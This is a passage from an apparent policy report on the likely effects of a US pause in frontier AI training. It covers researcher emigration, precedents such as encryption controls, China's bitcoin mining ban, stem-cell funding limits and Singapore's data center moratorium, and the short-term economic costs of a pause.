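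China is making it harder for AI talent to leave the country. In May 2026 the government began requiring some top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that by September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of certain executives, and that new rules for enforcing exit bans took effect on September 15. Both articles rely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many people the curbs cover. The curbs may backfire by giving ambitious engineers a reason to leave before they become important enough to need permission. They may also discourage Chinese researchers in America from going home.

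### What visa limits and taxes do to skilled work

Migration counts can't show how many people move because of a policy, because pay, politics and China's own AI industry were all changing at once. The best causal evidence on companies is *How do restrictions on high-skilled immigration affect offshoring?* (Glennon, 2024), which links H-1B visa records to data on American multinationals and the businesses they own abroad.

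Glennon studied two sudden shortages of H-1B visas. In 2004 the annual cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000, which hurt companies that relied heavily on H-1B workers more than companies that did not. In some later years, applications exceeded the cap and the government held a lottery, which randomly denied some companies the workers they had chosen. In both cases, companies short of visas hired more people abroad, in existing offices and in new ones. For each visa refused, the average multinational hired about 0.4 people abroad, and the most international companies hired about 0.9.

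The biggest increases were in Canada, India and China, according to a summary of Glennon's 2019 interview, *How Restricting Skilled Immigration Could Spur Offshoring*. Research-intensive software companies expanded abroad the most, and foreign affiliates also took out more patents. This is a serious concern because multinationals do 80% of American research and development, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring*.

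How far the result applies to a pause depends on how the law is written. Visa limits left the work legal, so a company that could not staff a project in Seattle could move it to Vancouver. A ban on training within American borders would also let companies move the work abroad, and large AI companies already have foreign offices. A ban that applied to American companies wherever they operated would prevent this. Frontier training would also be harder to move because it needs a huge cluster, whereas much of the work in Glennon's study needed little more than an office and ordinary computers.

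In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (2017), the economists Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson tracked star scientists, defined as the top 5% of inventors by number of patents, from 1977 to 2010. For each pair of American states, they compared moves before and after a tax change. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1% relative to another, the flow of stars toward it rose by about 1.8% in the long run. Corporate taxes had a similar effect, with an elasticity of 1.9, which suggests that scientists also move because employers do. The moves came after the tax changes, not before, so the taxes probably caused them.

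An elasticity of 1.8 applies to the small number of people who move each year, so it implies only a small change in the whole workforce. If 2.3% of researchers leave each year and the rewards abroad improve by 10%, the share leaving rises to about 2.7%. Moving to another country is also harder than moving from New York to Texas, which requires no visa or new language. But a pause would ban a kind of work altogether, and a study of tax rates is weak evidence of how people would respond to that.

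### What keeps researchers in place

Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, argues that Chinese labs struggle to hire people who work in the United States. The labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs pay. They are short of compute, so their researchers are less free to try new ideas, and researchers there learn less about frontier work. The labs are also small. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount. Qian concludes that any brain drain would be too small to change frontier progress during a slowdown.

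That argument is convincing for pacing, because American labs would still have the best models and the most chips. A full pause would weaken part of it. CSET's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, an older survey of AI PhD graduates, found that 83% stayed to work in the United States. Many of them cited their research interests and the chance to work on interesting technical problems. A ban on frontier training would take away some of the most interesting problems, though researchers could still work on safety, cheaper inference and new applications.

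High pay would keep people at American labs for longer. Even if a pause halved salaries there, they would still be about four times as high as salaries at Chinese labs. Companies might not need to cut pay that much, because they could keep earning money from existing models.

Immigration rules can discourage foreign researchers from leaving a country or force them to leave. Some may stay in the United States because they fear they couldn't get back in. But an H-1B holder who loses a job generally has only 60 days to find another sponsor, so if a pause led to layoffs, people who wanted to stay could soon have to leave. A government planning a pause could prevent much of this by giving them more time.

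### Could a barred researcher train a frontier model elsewhere?

A researcher who moved abroad to escape a pause would need an employer with a very large cluster, like the 100,000 or more chips that probably trained GPT-6 Astra. China is the obvious destination because several of its companies are close to the frontier, but they don't have enough chips for the researchers they already employ. China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that cheap power only helps it run less efficient chips and cannot replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks.

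Companies can rent American chips in other countries. 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and that most of the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad is in Malaysia and Singapore. The work moved abroad, but most of the researchers stayed at home. The scale may be too small for a frontier lab, though. The 300 or so servers that the Chinese engineers with the suitcases rented in Malaysia held about 2,400 chips, at the usual eight per server, which is roughly 2% of what GPT-6 Astra needed.

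The Gulf states are more plausible hosts for a lab with time to build. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are expanding their AI infrastructure and energy supply, according to Semafor's *Reports* (2025), and BCG finds that the Emirates are quickly gaining on Britain as a destination for AI workers. But the Gulf states would still need American-designed chips.

Spare computing capacity is scarce now. Amazon, which runs one of the largest cloud businesses, says it can't meet customers' demand this year or next. But a pause might itself ease the shortage, because American chips no longer used for training could serve users instead, and that would free foreign data centers to train models for others.

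The US government could do a good deal to stop companies from moving their work abroad. 80,000 Hours reports that when it threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. But the November 2026 rule on rented compute is aimed at Chinese customers. To stop an American lab from resuming its work in Abu Dhabi, the US government would have to extend the rule to companies that had left because of the pause.

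Research on new methods is easier to move abroad than training, because many useful discoveries have needed only a few chips. Barnett suggests that inspectors could enforce limits on research by tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, but acknowledges that this would fail if the researchers moved to states that refused to cooperate. A government that limited research as well as training would therefore have more reason to worry about emigration than one that limited only training.

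### Moving a company, a data center or money

In a six-month pause, capital and a few people might move abroad, but there would be little time to build anything with them. Investors can send money overseas in a day, but a new lab also needs chips, buildings and power connections. A company can change its legal home within months, but its staff, customers and rented clusters stay where they are unless it moves them too. Large data centers effectively can't move, and replacing one abroad takes years.

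Manus is the clearest recent case of an AI company that moved. It began in China and relocated to Singapore, and Meta then bought it for $2 billion. According to The Straits Times, Beijing ordered Meta to undo the deal, and the authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China while they investigated. Manus was easy to move because it built agents on other companies' models and had no training clusters of its own.

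The United States has less power than China to keep people from leaving, but it has more power over the chips a relocated company would need, and it could also bar that company from selling to American customers. OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore lose a lot by moving. A new company founded abroad by people who had quit would have less to lose, and might be more likely than an existing company moving.

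### The case that a long pause would do lasting damage

This argument is most persuasive for people who have not yet chosen where to work. A professor in California with children at school may wait out a pause of two or three years, but a 22-year-old in Beijing or Bangalore choosing a doctoral program will go where frontier research is happening. If the United States stopped training frontier models for five years, several classes of graduates would build their careers elsewhere, and their students and colleagues would have reason to join them. Arrivals in the United States have already collapsed without a pause, and China keeps a growing share of the researchers it educates.

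Departures could also add up over a long pause. If a pause raised the 2.3% yearly loss tenfold, about 11% of this group would leave within six months and half within three years. Nobody knows how much a pause would actually raise the rate, but the example shows why a short pause would provide little evidence about the effects of a long one. Those who left would also gain experience of training newer models, which the people who stayed would lack when the pause ended.

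The Trump administration's cuts to research funding give a partial indication of how researchers might respond to a pause. After the cuts, foreign universities set up programs to recruit American scientists. *Meet the Researchers Leaving US Due to Trump's Funding Cuts* reports that more than half of American states have lost scientists to such programs, and that physics PhD graduates left the country in 2025 at the highest rate in 30 years. Nobody can measure the overall change, according to the article, but the episode shows that other countries start recruiting quickly when a leading country becomes less attractive to researchers.

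The argument that a pause would drive researchers abroad depends on their having somewhere to go. It is strongest if one country pauses alone for years while others can get enough chips, and much weaker if the main rivals pause too or if export controls on chips work. According to Semafor, more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers never left China to study or work, so China's gains also depend less on returning researchers than the famous examples suggest. If AI systems take over more of the research during a long pause, losing researchers will matter less than losing the chips those systems run on.

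## What happened when one country restricted other technologies?

When one country alone restricts a technology, some of the work usually moves abroad. How much moves, and how fast, depends on what the work needs. World bitcoin mining recovered within about six months of a Chinese ban, partly because miners could ship their machines. Data centers that Singapore would not allow took years to appear in Malaysia because they had to be built there. In the one case where scientists in several countries stopped together, there was almost nowhere else to do the work.

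### Encryption controls in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is mathematics written as software, so it is the closest precedent for Andreessen's argument that governments can't ban math and code.

For much of the 1990s, the United States regulated exports of strong encryption like exports of weapons. The U.S. Munitions List covered products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the number. In late 1996, the Clinton administration moved the controls to the Commerce Department, which allowed exports of up to 56 bits if the manufacturer planned to add "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain the key. The government loosened the rules considerably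 in January 2000. The remaining controls included a review before sale and licenses for sales to foreign governments and militaries, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*.

By 1999, foreign companies had built an encryption industry. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries 17 months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption, such as the Swiss-designed IDEA with its 128-bit key, and foreign products were on average as good as American ones. Some foreign companies told customers that buying American products meant red tape and weak encryption.

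The survey's best example of lost business is Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American companies were losing much more than encryption sales.

In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar say the 1999 survey showed that the controls did not reduce the availability of encryption abroad and put American companies at a disadvantage. The survey can't fully support the claim about availability, because a count of products doesn't show how many people used them, or how many would have existed without the controls at a time when the internet was creating demand everywhere. Hoffman and colleagues suggested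 that someone combine their counts with economic data to explain the growth. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that wanted looser rules, helped pay for their research.

The controls may well have delayed strong encryption for ordinary users. Anyone abroad could download the source code of strong encryption for free, which is why the Cato Institute called the controls futile, but most people use whatever security comes with their software. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged companies from improving its security. The industry also stayed in the United States, which made 963 of the 1,619 encryption products known in December 1997.

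The controls also faced First Amendment challenges, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* discusses several of the court rulings. In the best-known case, Daniel Bernstein, who had been a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a license. A federal appeals panel ruled in May 1999 that source code, as cryptographers use it, is a form of expression, and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it in advance. The ruling never became binding precedent because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing.

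Bernstein's argument could still make it hard for the US government to stop people from publishing AI methods or code. It would be much harder to argue that running 100,000 chips for several months is speech. It is less clear whether a model's weights count as expression, since nobody can read them the way a cryptographer reads source code.

Published AI methods and open-weight models spread as easily as encryption software did. But anyone with an encryption program could run it on an ordinary computer, whereas frontier AI also needs advanced chips. The American encryption rules also let companies develop and sell whatever they liked in the United States, so they are a better precedent for a ban on exporting model weights than for a pause in training.

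### China's ban on bitcoin mining

In June 2021 China, then the largest Bitcoin-mining country, banned mining. Miners run specialized computers that make huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the first to find an answer receives new coins. The number of guesses per second is called the hashrate.

Miners had begun to leave before the ban. China's share of world hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Rauchs's *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (2021). When the ban came, world hashrate fell 38% in a month (Rauchs, *Geographic shift*, 2021). It reached its low on June 27, had almost fully recovered by December 21, and set a record the following February, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The table shows where the machines were, based on the centre's data.

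| Share of world hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The reported figure of zero for China's share of mining is almost certainly wrong. It jumped to 22% in September, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that anyone could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. More likely, many miners never stopped, but used foreign proxy servers to disguise their location until they felt safer. Germany and Ireland appeared to gain mining while China's figure was zero, although the researchers knew of hardly any mines there. The recovery of the world total is well established, but nobody knows exactly how much of it came from machines moved to another country.

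Covert mining has continued in China. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the country's share of the world's mining power at 14.1% in late 2025. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) puts it at 12.2% in mid-2026, behind only the United States and Russia. The 2026 share is about 115 quintillion guesses per second, nearly three times the Cambridge estimate for January 2022, at least partly because machines have become faster. Much of this mining may be in the Xinjiang region. Industry sources told TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) that distributors were delivering large batches of machines there, but Philpot thinks enforcement in the region is now reducing the mining.

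The Chinese government wanted to end bitcoin mining, so it intended the loss of business. Research cited by the Cambridge centre suggests that the ban also had the unintended effect of worsening bitcoin's environmental footprint, probably because miners lost access to Chinese hydropower.

Bitcoin mining was unusually easy to move. Chinese miners already trucked machines between provinces every year to follow cheap electricity. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61%. Bitcoin also pays out roughly the same number of coins regardless of how many machines compete for them, so each machine that shut down in China raised the income of miners elsewhere. Kazakhstan took in many of the miners but then suffered repeated power cuts. It later raised taxes on mining and cracked down on unregistered sites.

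Both frontier AI and bitcoin mining need specialized chips and a lot of electricity. But mining machines work independently, so a miner can earn money with only ten of them. In that respect mining is more like inference than training, and a frontier training cluster would be hard to rebuild abroad within six months. China also let miners take their machines abroad, whereas the United States could try to keep its chips in the country.

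### American limits on stem-cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Isolating them destroys an embryo. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with state or private money, but they had to keep that work in separate laboratories. The limits lasted until March 2009.

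Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by following citations. They took 16 important stem-cell papers from before the policy and counted the later papers that cited them, separating those led from the United States from those led from elsewhere. The American share might have fallen anyway as other countries did more science, so they did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that scientists also discovered in 1998. It was a similarly exciting field, and the policy did not touch it. Their estimate amounts to a ratio of ratios:

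effect = change in US relative to foreign output, stem cells ÷ the same change, RNA interference

American follow-on research was an estimated 51% below the level expected without the policy in 2001, 59% below it in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Papers take six months to a year to appear, so the August decision can't explain most of the decline in 2001. The new administration had put applications for stem-cell grants on hold months earlier, and uncertainty alone may have discouraged scientists. Talk of an AI pause could similarly discourage investment before any law passed.

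Rich universities got around the policy most easily. Output at the top 25 American universities fell by about a third on average but recovered almost completely after 2003, while other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. Scientists seem to have coped more by finding other money and partners than by emigrating, though citation counts would not show every move.

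Other studies found no lasting damage. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,847 papers on these cells up to 2010. Americans contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference and more than in other stem-cell research. *Differential Impact of Science Policy* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found that the American share rose from 22% before the limits to 31% in 2006–2008. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) also found no decline over the decade.

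These results conflict less than they seem to. The 22% is based on very few papers, because the field produced only 42 in the five years after Thomson's discovery. A total up to 2010 mostly reflects the years after the recovery. Furman and colleagues had more data for the early years because they counted every paper that cited the founding research. Research most likely dipped for about three years, then recovered almost completely in the country as a whole.

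The limits did change where the work happened. American states provided $250 million for research on these cells in 2007 alone, and the work became concentrated in the states that paid for it, above all California. Almost 30% of American papers had foreign co-authors, mostly from countries with permissive rules. Interviews in China, India and Brazil, which Vakili and colleagues cite, suggest that people there saw American reluctance as a chance to establish themselves in the field.

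AI companies fund frontier development with private money, so cutting off federal grants would hardly slow them. A real pause would have to ban the work no matter who paid for it, so developers couldn't turn to private money as Harvard did. The quick American recovery is therefore weak evidence that a pause would be harmless, and equally weak evidence that it would fail.

### Singapore's moratorium on data centers

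In 2019 Singapore's government told the industry that it was temporarily pausing the growth of data centers, which use a lot of the country's scarce land, water and energy, according to EDB, its economic development agency. Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres* reports that companies could not start new sites, though they finished some existing projects and expansions. The pause ended in 2022, but the government then rationed new capacity. It received more than 20 bids for the first allocation and gave 80 megawatts to four operators, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore Picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in Data Centre Pilot Programme*. In August 2026 four operators won another 200 megawatts, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026).

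Much of the growth went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. By mid-2026 Johor had 1,110 megawatts in operation and 602 under construction, according to *再过半年，东南亚最大的机房群就不在新加坡了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Estimates for Singapore range from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000 megawatts, so seven years after the moratorium began, Johor had either just caught up with Singapore or reached a little over half its capacity.

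The moratorium explains only part of Johor's surge. The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite* reports that S&P attributes the surge to demand spilling over from Singapore. But the worldwide AI boom arrived in the same years, and Johor was cheaper than Singapore regardless of the moratorium. Land there costs between a fiftieth and a twentieth as much, and electricity about half as much. Gupta's *Malaysia’s data centre pipeline beats neighbours, but Singapore will keep premium status* reports JPMorgan's view that Malaysia now attracts investment on its own merits, including building costs of $7 million per megawatt against Singapore's $12 million.

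Far more data center capacity was announced than built. Malaysia's power utility has approved 8,300 megawatts for 59 data center projects, but they draw about an eighth of that. Chinese contractors can build a data center in 8 to 12 months, but the large transformers it needs take 29 to 48 months to arrive. An AI company that relocated would face the same delay unless it could rent a site that already had power.

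Singapore kept its existing data centers but lost much of the growth. Because of the shortage, customers paid rents of $330 to $475 per kilowatt a month, more than double those in Sydney or Northern Virginia, and the owners of existing buildings gained. Singapore also keeps work that needs very fast responses or must legally stay in the country, according to The Business Times' *Singapore plays premium data centre game as Johor, Batam take on scale*.

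Some of the profit from Johor may also return to Singapore. DayOne, a Singapore-based developer, has raised 30 billion ringgit (about $7.3 billion) to build in Johor, according to *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026). Johor bears more of the local burden. Residents have protested, and the state has banned the two types of data center that use the most water, according to *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Like Kazakhstan, Johor welcomed the displaced business and then began to restrict it.

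Singapore's policy is the closest precedent for Sanders's data center bill, but Singapore had no export ban like the bill's and did nothing to keep chips out of Johor. Johor needed only about a gigawatt to match the lower estimates of Singapore's capacity, whereas the American companies that own most of the world's AI compute would have to find far more power and many more sites.

### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 and 1975

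In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that they might create a dangerous microbe by accident. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter asking scientists around the world to put off certain experiments, including ones that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer-causing viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied, though no law required them to.

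The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, roughly 150 people, mostly scientists, from more than a dozen countries met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. They advised against the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the precautions into rules for the research it funded.

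Little work moved abroad because laboratories in the other leading countries were also holding back, and scientists who waited lost little ground to them. The pause delayed a few kinds of experiment by some months but did no obvious harm to American biotechnology. Genentech, one of the industry's first companies, opened near San Francisco in 1976.

Frontier AI resembles this case in some ways. A small number of groups lead the field, and some of the people who know it best are asking for restraint. The main difference is money. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, and points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for market dominance ahead of planned share sales. In 1974 the biologists depended mainly on public grants and had almost nothing to sell. Their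 funding agencies and journals could also punish anyone who ignored the pause, but they have no such power over AI companies.

### How frontier AI compares

The table sets an American pause beside the five cases.

| Restriction | How easily the inputs move | Capable rivals | Length | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption controls | Very easily, as software | Companies in dozens of countries | Most of the 1990s | Partial, since other producers had some controls of their own |
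| China's mining ban | Easily, as portable machines | Any country with cheap power | Since 2021 | None |
| US stem-cell limits | Fairly easily, as cells and skills | A few laboratories at first, then many | 2001 to 2009 | None, though some countries had stricter rules |
| Singapore's moratorium | Money easily, buildings not at all | Several neighbors | 2019 to 2022, then rationing | None |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Fairly easily, as materials and skills | Laboratories in several countries | About seven months | Broad and voluntary |
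| US pause in frontier training | Methods easily, large clusters with difficulty | A few companies, nearly all of them Chinese | Set by the law | None if the US acts alone |

Five cases are too few to say how much each feature matters, but comparing mining with Singapore is still useful because both concerned computing and no government blocked the equipment. Miners restored the world total in half a year because much of their equipment already existed and could be moved wherever there was power. Singapore's neighbors had to build new facilities, which took most of a decade. An AI lab that left the United States would be closer to the position of Singapore's neighbors, since it would need a new cluster.

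Encryption is a better guide to what happens once people can get around a pause. If somebody abroad published the weights of a stronger model, the model would spread as freely as encryption software did, and American controls on training would not stop Americans from downloading it.

The number of rivals is a stronger argument against a pause than the mobility of the inputs. Displaced mining spread across a dozen countries, none of which gained much of an advantage over China. An American pause in AI would mainly benefit one country, China, whose models are already only a few months behind. Even if less work moved abroad than in the other cases, the work that did move, or that Chinese companies were doing anyway, could matter more.

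### The restrictions that people forget

People remember the restrictions on encryption and bitcoin because they failed publicly. When a country quietly gives up a technology, there are no companies or products to count, so a list of famous cases probably makes restrictions look less effective than they are.

Some technologies have stayed undeveloped for decades. No one is known to have cloned a human being, although biologists cloned a sheep in 1996. A Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 went to prison, and no industry developed elsewhere to continue the work. Opposition has prevented even small outdoor experiments in cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply more than half of American electricity by 2000, but nuclear's share has stayed around 20%, partly because regulation made new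 plants expensive.

Supporters of a pause choose these examples because they favor their case, just as opponents choose encryption. Human cloning has little commercial value, and several countries kept building nuclear reactors after the United States had almost stopped. None of these technologies promised quick profits on the scale that AI investors expect. Their history suggests that governments can restrict a technology that frightens people and makes little money, but that restricting AI would be much harder.

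Vakili and colleagues compared every country's stem-cell research, which avoids relying on hand-picked examples. Ten countries, including Germany, France and Japan, had laws or customs that held back work on embryonic stem cells. These countries contributed to 11% of the papers on embryonic stem cells but 28% of those on other stem cells. Some of that gap may reflect scientists' own reluctance, and we can't tell from these shares whether the world did less embryonic research or only did it elsewhere. But the restrictions seem to have held for years, and the countries' scientists stayed prominent in the rest of stem-cell research. This suggests that a country can give up one line of work without losing the whole field.

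## What would a pause do to investment, markets and jobs at first?

A pause in frontier training would probably lower American GDP by 0.3 to 0.5% in its first year, provided it did not set off a credit crisis. More than half of that loss would come from falling share prices. Cuts in equipment spending would contribute less because American companies import most of the equipment they would stop buying. The lost orders would do more harm in Taiwan and South Korea.

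### What the AI boom adds to GDP

GDP counts only goods and services produced inside the country. When an American company installs a $1 million server made in Taiwan, statisticians record $1 million of investment and then subtract $1 million of imports, so American GDP stays the same.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates the boom's effects using the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. He reports that companies spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centers and the equipment inside them. Spending above the earlier trend accounts for about 1.3% of GDP. He assumes that companies import 75% of that extra investment, including some 90% of the computers but only 10% of the construction. The domestic part is therefore 1.3% × 0.25, or about 0.3% of GDP, and the model gives the same figure for what the buildout adds to GDP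 by the third quarter of 2026. Including the accompanying stock-market boom raises the total to about 0.6%. Together, the buildout and the stock-market boom have lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

Subtracting all AI investment from GDP growth produces much more alarming figures, but they are misleading. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported an earlier calculation by Furman that left out spending on data centers and information technology. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who studies the financing of data centers, says in Columbia Business School's *Financial Risk Hiding Inside AI Boom*, "We’d basically be in a recession right now without data centers." This method removes spending on imported equipment without also removing the matching deduction for imports in GDP. It also assumes that the workers and money would otherwise have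 sat idle. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, likewise find that AI investment's contribution to American growth shrinks once they count imports.

Furman also estimated that if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. He expected "nothing resembling a recession". The economy is already at full employment, with inflation above the Federal Reserve's target, so some of the boom's extra demand has only pushed up interest rates and held back other investment, such as housing. If AI investment fell, lower rates would help that investment recover.

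He cautions that this is only one model. It treats booms and busts as almost symmetric, but real busts often include bankruptcies and panics, which have no equivalent in booms. A pause would also give up future growth. If data center spending kept rising by half a percent of GDP a year, that alone would raise GDP by about 0.7% by the end of 2028.

### How much of the spending depends on training

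The hyperscalers, which build the largest data centers, include Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Capital Economics, a research firm, expects their spending to double to about $800 billion in 2026 and reach $1 trillion in 2027, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63% of American GDP a year, in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*.

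Companies could still cancel much of that $10.3 trillion, but they have already committed a good deal of money. The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, exceed $4 trillion, according to the Chinese-language World Journal article *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. They would owe this money even if a government stopped them from training new models.

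A pause would leave the demand for inference in place, so its effect on investment depends on how much compute goes to research and training. Based on Epoch AI's figures, given earlier, frontier research and training take roughly 15% of the world total if all five leading developers put half of their compute into research, as OpenAI does. The final training runs take 10 to 23% of research compute, or 1.5 to 3.5% of the world total.

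If a government stopped all of this research, the freed chips would add about 18% to the compute available for everything else. That equals roughly four months of growth at the 63% annual rate that the investment blog Bayesian Investor assumes for the next few years. Amazon has more customers than it can serve, so users could probably use the extra capacity, and companies would still have a reason to finish many of the data centers they have started.

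But companies are also building for customers they hope to attract with better models. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that the major AI companies would need about $2 trillion of revenue by the early 2030s to support this level of spending, which he thinks is very unlikely. A pause would make that revenue harder to reach, so investment could fall by more than the share of compute that goes to training.

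### How a fall would spread

**Share prices and household spending.** In a November discussion with Paul Krugman and Jared Bernstein, Furman agreed that the United States would feel a bust mainly through the fall in stock-market wealth, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Bivens calculates that if share prices fell enough to cut household wealth by $10 trillion, and people cut their yearly spending by about 2% of that loss, consumption would fall by $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP. The effect might take more than a year to appear, and it would begin with richer households, which own most of the shares.

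Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT appeared, so a fall in a few share prices could have a large effect. But Furman observed that stock-market busts alone have rarely caused recessions.

**Credit.** Borrowing is the main reason to fear something worse. Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that the hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds, the safer class of company debt, rose from under 1% to 10% in two years. She also points out that AI financing is circular, because the hyperscalers invest in AI developers, which then rent data centers from them. If a developer could no longer pay, a hyperscaler could lose a tenant and part of its investment at once.

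Companies are also issuing long-term debt to pay for chips that may become obsolete before the debt is repaid, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. A training pause could help or hurt the lenders. Existing chips might stay useful for longer if models stopped changing, but chips no longer needed for training would compete for the same customers and lower the rent each chip could earn.

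Governments might also have to pay more to borrow. Investors expect AI to raise growth and make public debts easier to carry, and the bank thinks losing that confidence could push down government bond prices. But a fall in companies' demand for loans would tend to lower interest rates. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on how much investors already expect AI to raise growth.

**Construction and jobs.** Only about a tenth of data center construction spending goes to imports, so a halt to building would eliminate more American jobs per dollar of spending cut than a halt to chip purchases. Other builders might hire some of the workers. Furman finds that spending on nonresidential construction, excluding data centers and power, fell 13% over the past year after adjusting for costs, so that spending could recover if interest rates fall.

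The AI boom has lowered the U.S. unemployment rate by 0.3 percentage points. If a pause reversed that, about half a million Americans would lose their jobs. Few of those jobs would depend on using AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effects on the labor market have so far been small and mixed. Adoption could also continue during a pause.

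Furman worries most that companies would lay people off in a recession, replace them with AI and never hire them back. "That terrifies me," he said. A pause on training would not prevent this, because employers could still use existing models.

**Suppliers abroad.** Krugman suggested that a decline in AI spending would mostly hit Taiwan and South Korea. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, according to *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网). The IMF has also raised its growth forecasts for Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand because they supply AI hardware, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). An American pause would hurt several of the governments whose help the United States would need for long-term chip controls.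 But phones and computers might become cheaper, because demand from data centers has raised the price of memory chips.

**Tax revenue.** Federal taxes take roughly 17% of GDP, so a 0.5% fall in GDP would cost the US Treasury about $29 billion a year. Lower share prices would add to the loss because investors would have smaller gains to pay tax on. Corporate tax revenue might rise at first. American companies can deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they install it, so a profitable company that bought fewer chips would have a higher taxable profit.

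### Official scenarios for an AI slump

In October 2026 the IMF published a scenario in which disappointing productivity or profits lead to a sharp fall in AI investment and asset prices. In this scenario, world GDP in 2028 is 1.1% lower than in the IMF's main forecast, and American output is 1.8% lower, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). Petya Koeva Brooks, a deputy research director at the IMF, said even this would probably not slow growth to the level of a global recession.

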